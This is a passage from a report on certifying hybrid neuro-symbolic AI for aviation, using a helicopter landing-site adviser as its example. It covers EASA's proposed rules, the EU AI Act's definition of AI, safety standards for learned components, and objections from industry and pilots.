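EASA also asks for a precise description of the conditions in which the system may operate. The operational domain describes these conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain describes them in more detail for the AI part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes for writing both. The adviser's parts may have different limits. If the network works at heights of 30 to 150 metres, but the slope measurement that the rules need is reliable only up to 100 metres, the whole adviser can operate only between 30 and 100 metres.

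EASA treats these domains as a substitute for tracing outputs to requirements. Nobody can explain why the network labelled a particular patch as grass, but the maker can show that the image was of a kind the network is meant to handle. This gives limited assurance, because a model can still fail inside its domain. When NEUROSYMLAND's network mistook a roof for ground, the scene may have been entirely within its domain, and the engine model failed on worn fans although they were one of the faults it was built to handle. A pilot can use the declared domain to decide when not to rely on the adviser, but still needs to know the error rate inside it.

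The development process has two stages, which EASA draws as a W instead of the traditional V. The first covers the data and knowledge, and the second covers the program that runs on the aircraft. The second stage matters because the maker may review the rules on a desktop computer and then convert them for a smaller one, where different rounding could move a site across a threshold.

### Evidence for the combination

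Issue 03 allows a maker to group one or more AI components into an "AI constituent", which behaves from the outside like an ordinary part and so fits into existing aviation engineering. This is convenient for a hybrid, because a network and a reasoning engine could belong to the same constituent, but good evidence for each part is not sufficient evidence for the whole.

Suppose the adviser may recommend an occupied site no more than once in 100,000 recommendations. One candidate site in 50 has a person on it, and the network misses one person in 200. Even with perfect rules, the adviser will recommend an occupied site once in 50 × 200 = 10,000 recommendations, ten times too often. The maker could improve the network until it misses only one person in 2,000, or add a heat sensor that misses one person in ten. The heat sensor is enough only if its misses are independent of the network's. If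 both tend to miss people under trees, together they will miss more than one person in 2,000. The maker therefore needs to test the network and the heat sensor on the same people.

These figures also have to be measured on the finished combination. If the experts later relax a rule to allow sites in parks, the share of occupied sites may rise from one in 50 to one in ten. The adviser would then make five times as many of these mistakes, even though the network hasn't changed.

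Research on certification supports asking for several kinds of evidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review which found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring in operation and limits built into the design each met only some of the objectives. The paper also reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. The adviser might need a level higher than C if a wrong landing site could destroy the helicopter and neither the pilot nor an independent check could reliably catch the error.

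EASA suggests that an AI tool the maker uses may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that people can rely on it, if its output receives full, independent verification. Otherwise, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A language model that drafts the adviser's rules would be almost impossible to qualify, so the rules would need that verification. Two rounds of expert comments, as in NEUROSYMLAND's development, may produce good rules, but they would not be a very independent check because the same experts helped to shape the rules. For a genetic algorithm that tunes membership functions, it is also much easier to verify the finished fuzzy system than to show that the search always produces a good one.

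### Explanations and monitoring in service

EASA wants different explanations for different people. A pilot choosing a site needs something like "Site 2 rejected: wire 15 metres away". Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need the technical details. For the adviser, these would include the camera image, the labels with their confidence values, the rules that fired and the version of each part.

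EASA also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The experiments with readable models support this warning, so showing the pilot a readable reason doesn't prove that the pilot will catch mistakes. To find out, the maker would have to test pilots in a simulator with deliberately wrong suggestions.

After approval, the operator has to monitor the system for declining performance or changing conditions, such as a new type of camera or a first winter with snow. During a flight, a monitor may also have to stop a bad decision. For Level 3 systems without a person watching, Issue 03 proposes delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the watching. This is close to the Simplex architecture and, as with NEUROSYMLAND, the monitor would need its own source of information.

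Two other ideas in Issue 03 could help the maker. The first is net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system might do when it fails, but under this idea a system shown to make flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. According to mefby, this would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a board at EASA would judge each case. The second idea is shadow operations, in which the adviser runs during real flights but nobody sees its suggestions. The maker could use these to collect evidence of the safety benefit.

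Shadow operations would show how often the adviser's choice differed from the pilot's, and inspectors could visit the sites afterwards to find out which was better. Finding out how pilots behave when they can see the suggestions would need a trial with the display switched on. A pilot who used to circle once more before landing might stop doing so, and part of the benefit would be lost. Lowering the assurance level before the trial's results were available would be risky.

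### The AI Act's definition applied to hybrids

The EU AI Act, which applies across industries, defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. EASA has adopted this definition almost word for word. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include logic- and knowledge-based approaches as well as machine learning. They exclude systems based on rules that only people have defined and that a computer carries out automatically.

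The two statements conflict if read literally, because people also wrote all the rules of a classical expert system. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 partly resolve this. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, which would include MYCIN because it draws conclusions from encoded knowledge. They exclude basic data processing and classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and judges positions with a fixed formula. The guidelines are not binding and call for each system to be assessed individually, so the following placements are only probable.

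| System | Under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four hand-written fuzzy speed rules | Probably outside | People chose every rule and number, and the program only evaluates a formula |
| Large expert system with a reasoning engine | Inside | It infers conclusions from encoded knowledge |
| Fuzzy system tuned on data | Probably inside | An algorithm set some of the numbers |
| Neural network with a hand-written guard | Inside | The network infers its outputs, whatever checks them afterwards |

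The first row is the most debatable, because engineers call the calculation fuzzy inference. But the legal classification depends on what the program does, and a weighted average of four numbers is hard to distinguish from the other formulas that the exclusion is meant to cover. The word "only" matters for the third row, because rules found by a genetic algorithm are not defined only by people, even if a programmer copies them into ordinary code. The same is true of rules that a language model drafted and experts approved, even when no language model runs in the finished product.

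The heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Pisa program for assigning workers to machines is close to one of the Act's listed examples, systems that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. An automated insulin pump could be high-risk as a medical device. The 2024 text set start dates of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as employment and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

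Neither date is decisive for the landing adviser, because the Act doesn't apply most of its high-risk duties directly to aviation products. Article 108 instead requires aviation rules to take the Act's requirements into account, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. Until those rules are in place, the adviser's maker must follow existing aviation law and any special condition.

EASA's approach may end up stricter on expert rules than the Act. The Act has detailed requirements for the quality of training data, but for a system that isn't trained, they apply only to the test data. It has no equivalent article on the quality of a knowledge base. Its general requirements for accuracy and risk management would still apply, but EASA's knowledge-based assurance directly addresses whether the rules are correct.

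### A conventional system supervising a learned one

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a press when someone reaches into it. It has four safety integrity levels, with 4 the strictest. The 2010 edition contains little about AI. One table lists using AI to correct faults as not recommended at levels 2 to 4. That entry applies only to that technique, but the standard includes no method for showing that a learned model is safe enough.

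ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is meant to fill the gap by sorting AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. The second class needs additional methods to meet the shortfall in those standards, and engineers can identify them. No known set of methods is sufficient for the third class. A small fuzzy system with proved properties might belong in the first class, while a network that recognises people would probably belong in the second or third.

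The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within the safety function from AI that stays outside it but can affect it indirectly. A network can be in the second group if all its commands pass through a conventional guard that can prevent the accident by itself. The ACAS Xu hybrid is different, because outside the listed boxes its networks give the safety advice and nothing checks it in flight.

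Retraining the network can make a hybrid system much less safe even if the guard that checks its proposals stays the same. Suppose the guard fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the network makes a dangerous proposal once every 100 hours, one will get through about every million hours. After retraining, the network might be more accurate on average but make a dangerous proposal every hour, so one would get through about every 10,000 hours. An operator therefore has to count how often the guard intervenes and repeat the safety calculation when the network changes.

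TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set them. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, still listed it as a draft in June 2026, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The aviation industry's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was also a draft in early October, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). A maker who starts work on the landing adviser now has to guess what the final versions of both will require.

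### Objections from industry and pilots

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that when EASA published NPA 2025-07, aviation firms were assessing whether compliance could slow development or weaken their competitive position, and experts expected it to require significant investment. Compliance could be particularly expensive for a hybrid system, because its maker needs evidence about the data, the knowledge and the combination of the two.

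EASA's general principle is proportionality, meaning that the effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. This helps the maker of a tool that suggests maintenance tips more than the maker of a landing adviser, where a mistake can kill. The work of complying may also lead makers to write a small set of rules as traditional code instead of using a reasoning engine. That would be reasonable for twenty rules, because inspectors can check such code completely. But if a company wrote hundreds of interacting rules as traditional code just to avoid the AI category, their combined effects would be just as hard to foresee.

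The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations argue in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) that AI must support pilots and never replace them, and that humans should keep full control in all operations. They also want systems to be transparent and explainable, and training to preserve pilots' basic skills. The landing adviser is compatible with this position as long as the pilot chooses the site, but Level 3 is not, because it includes operations with no person involved.

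The associations have an obvious interest in keeping pilots employed, but the landing adviser illustrates their concern about skills. A pilot who has accepted its first suggestion two hundred times has had little practice judging sites, and will need that skill when the network misses a wire. But full human control is not a sufficient safeguard if the pilot has three seconds to decide and no information except what the adviser displays.

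EASA has not yet replied publicly to the comments on its proposal. In September 2026, six months after the consultation closed, its rulemaking system still showed NPA 2025-07 as awaiting responses, AVweb reported.
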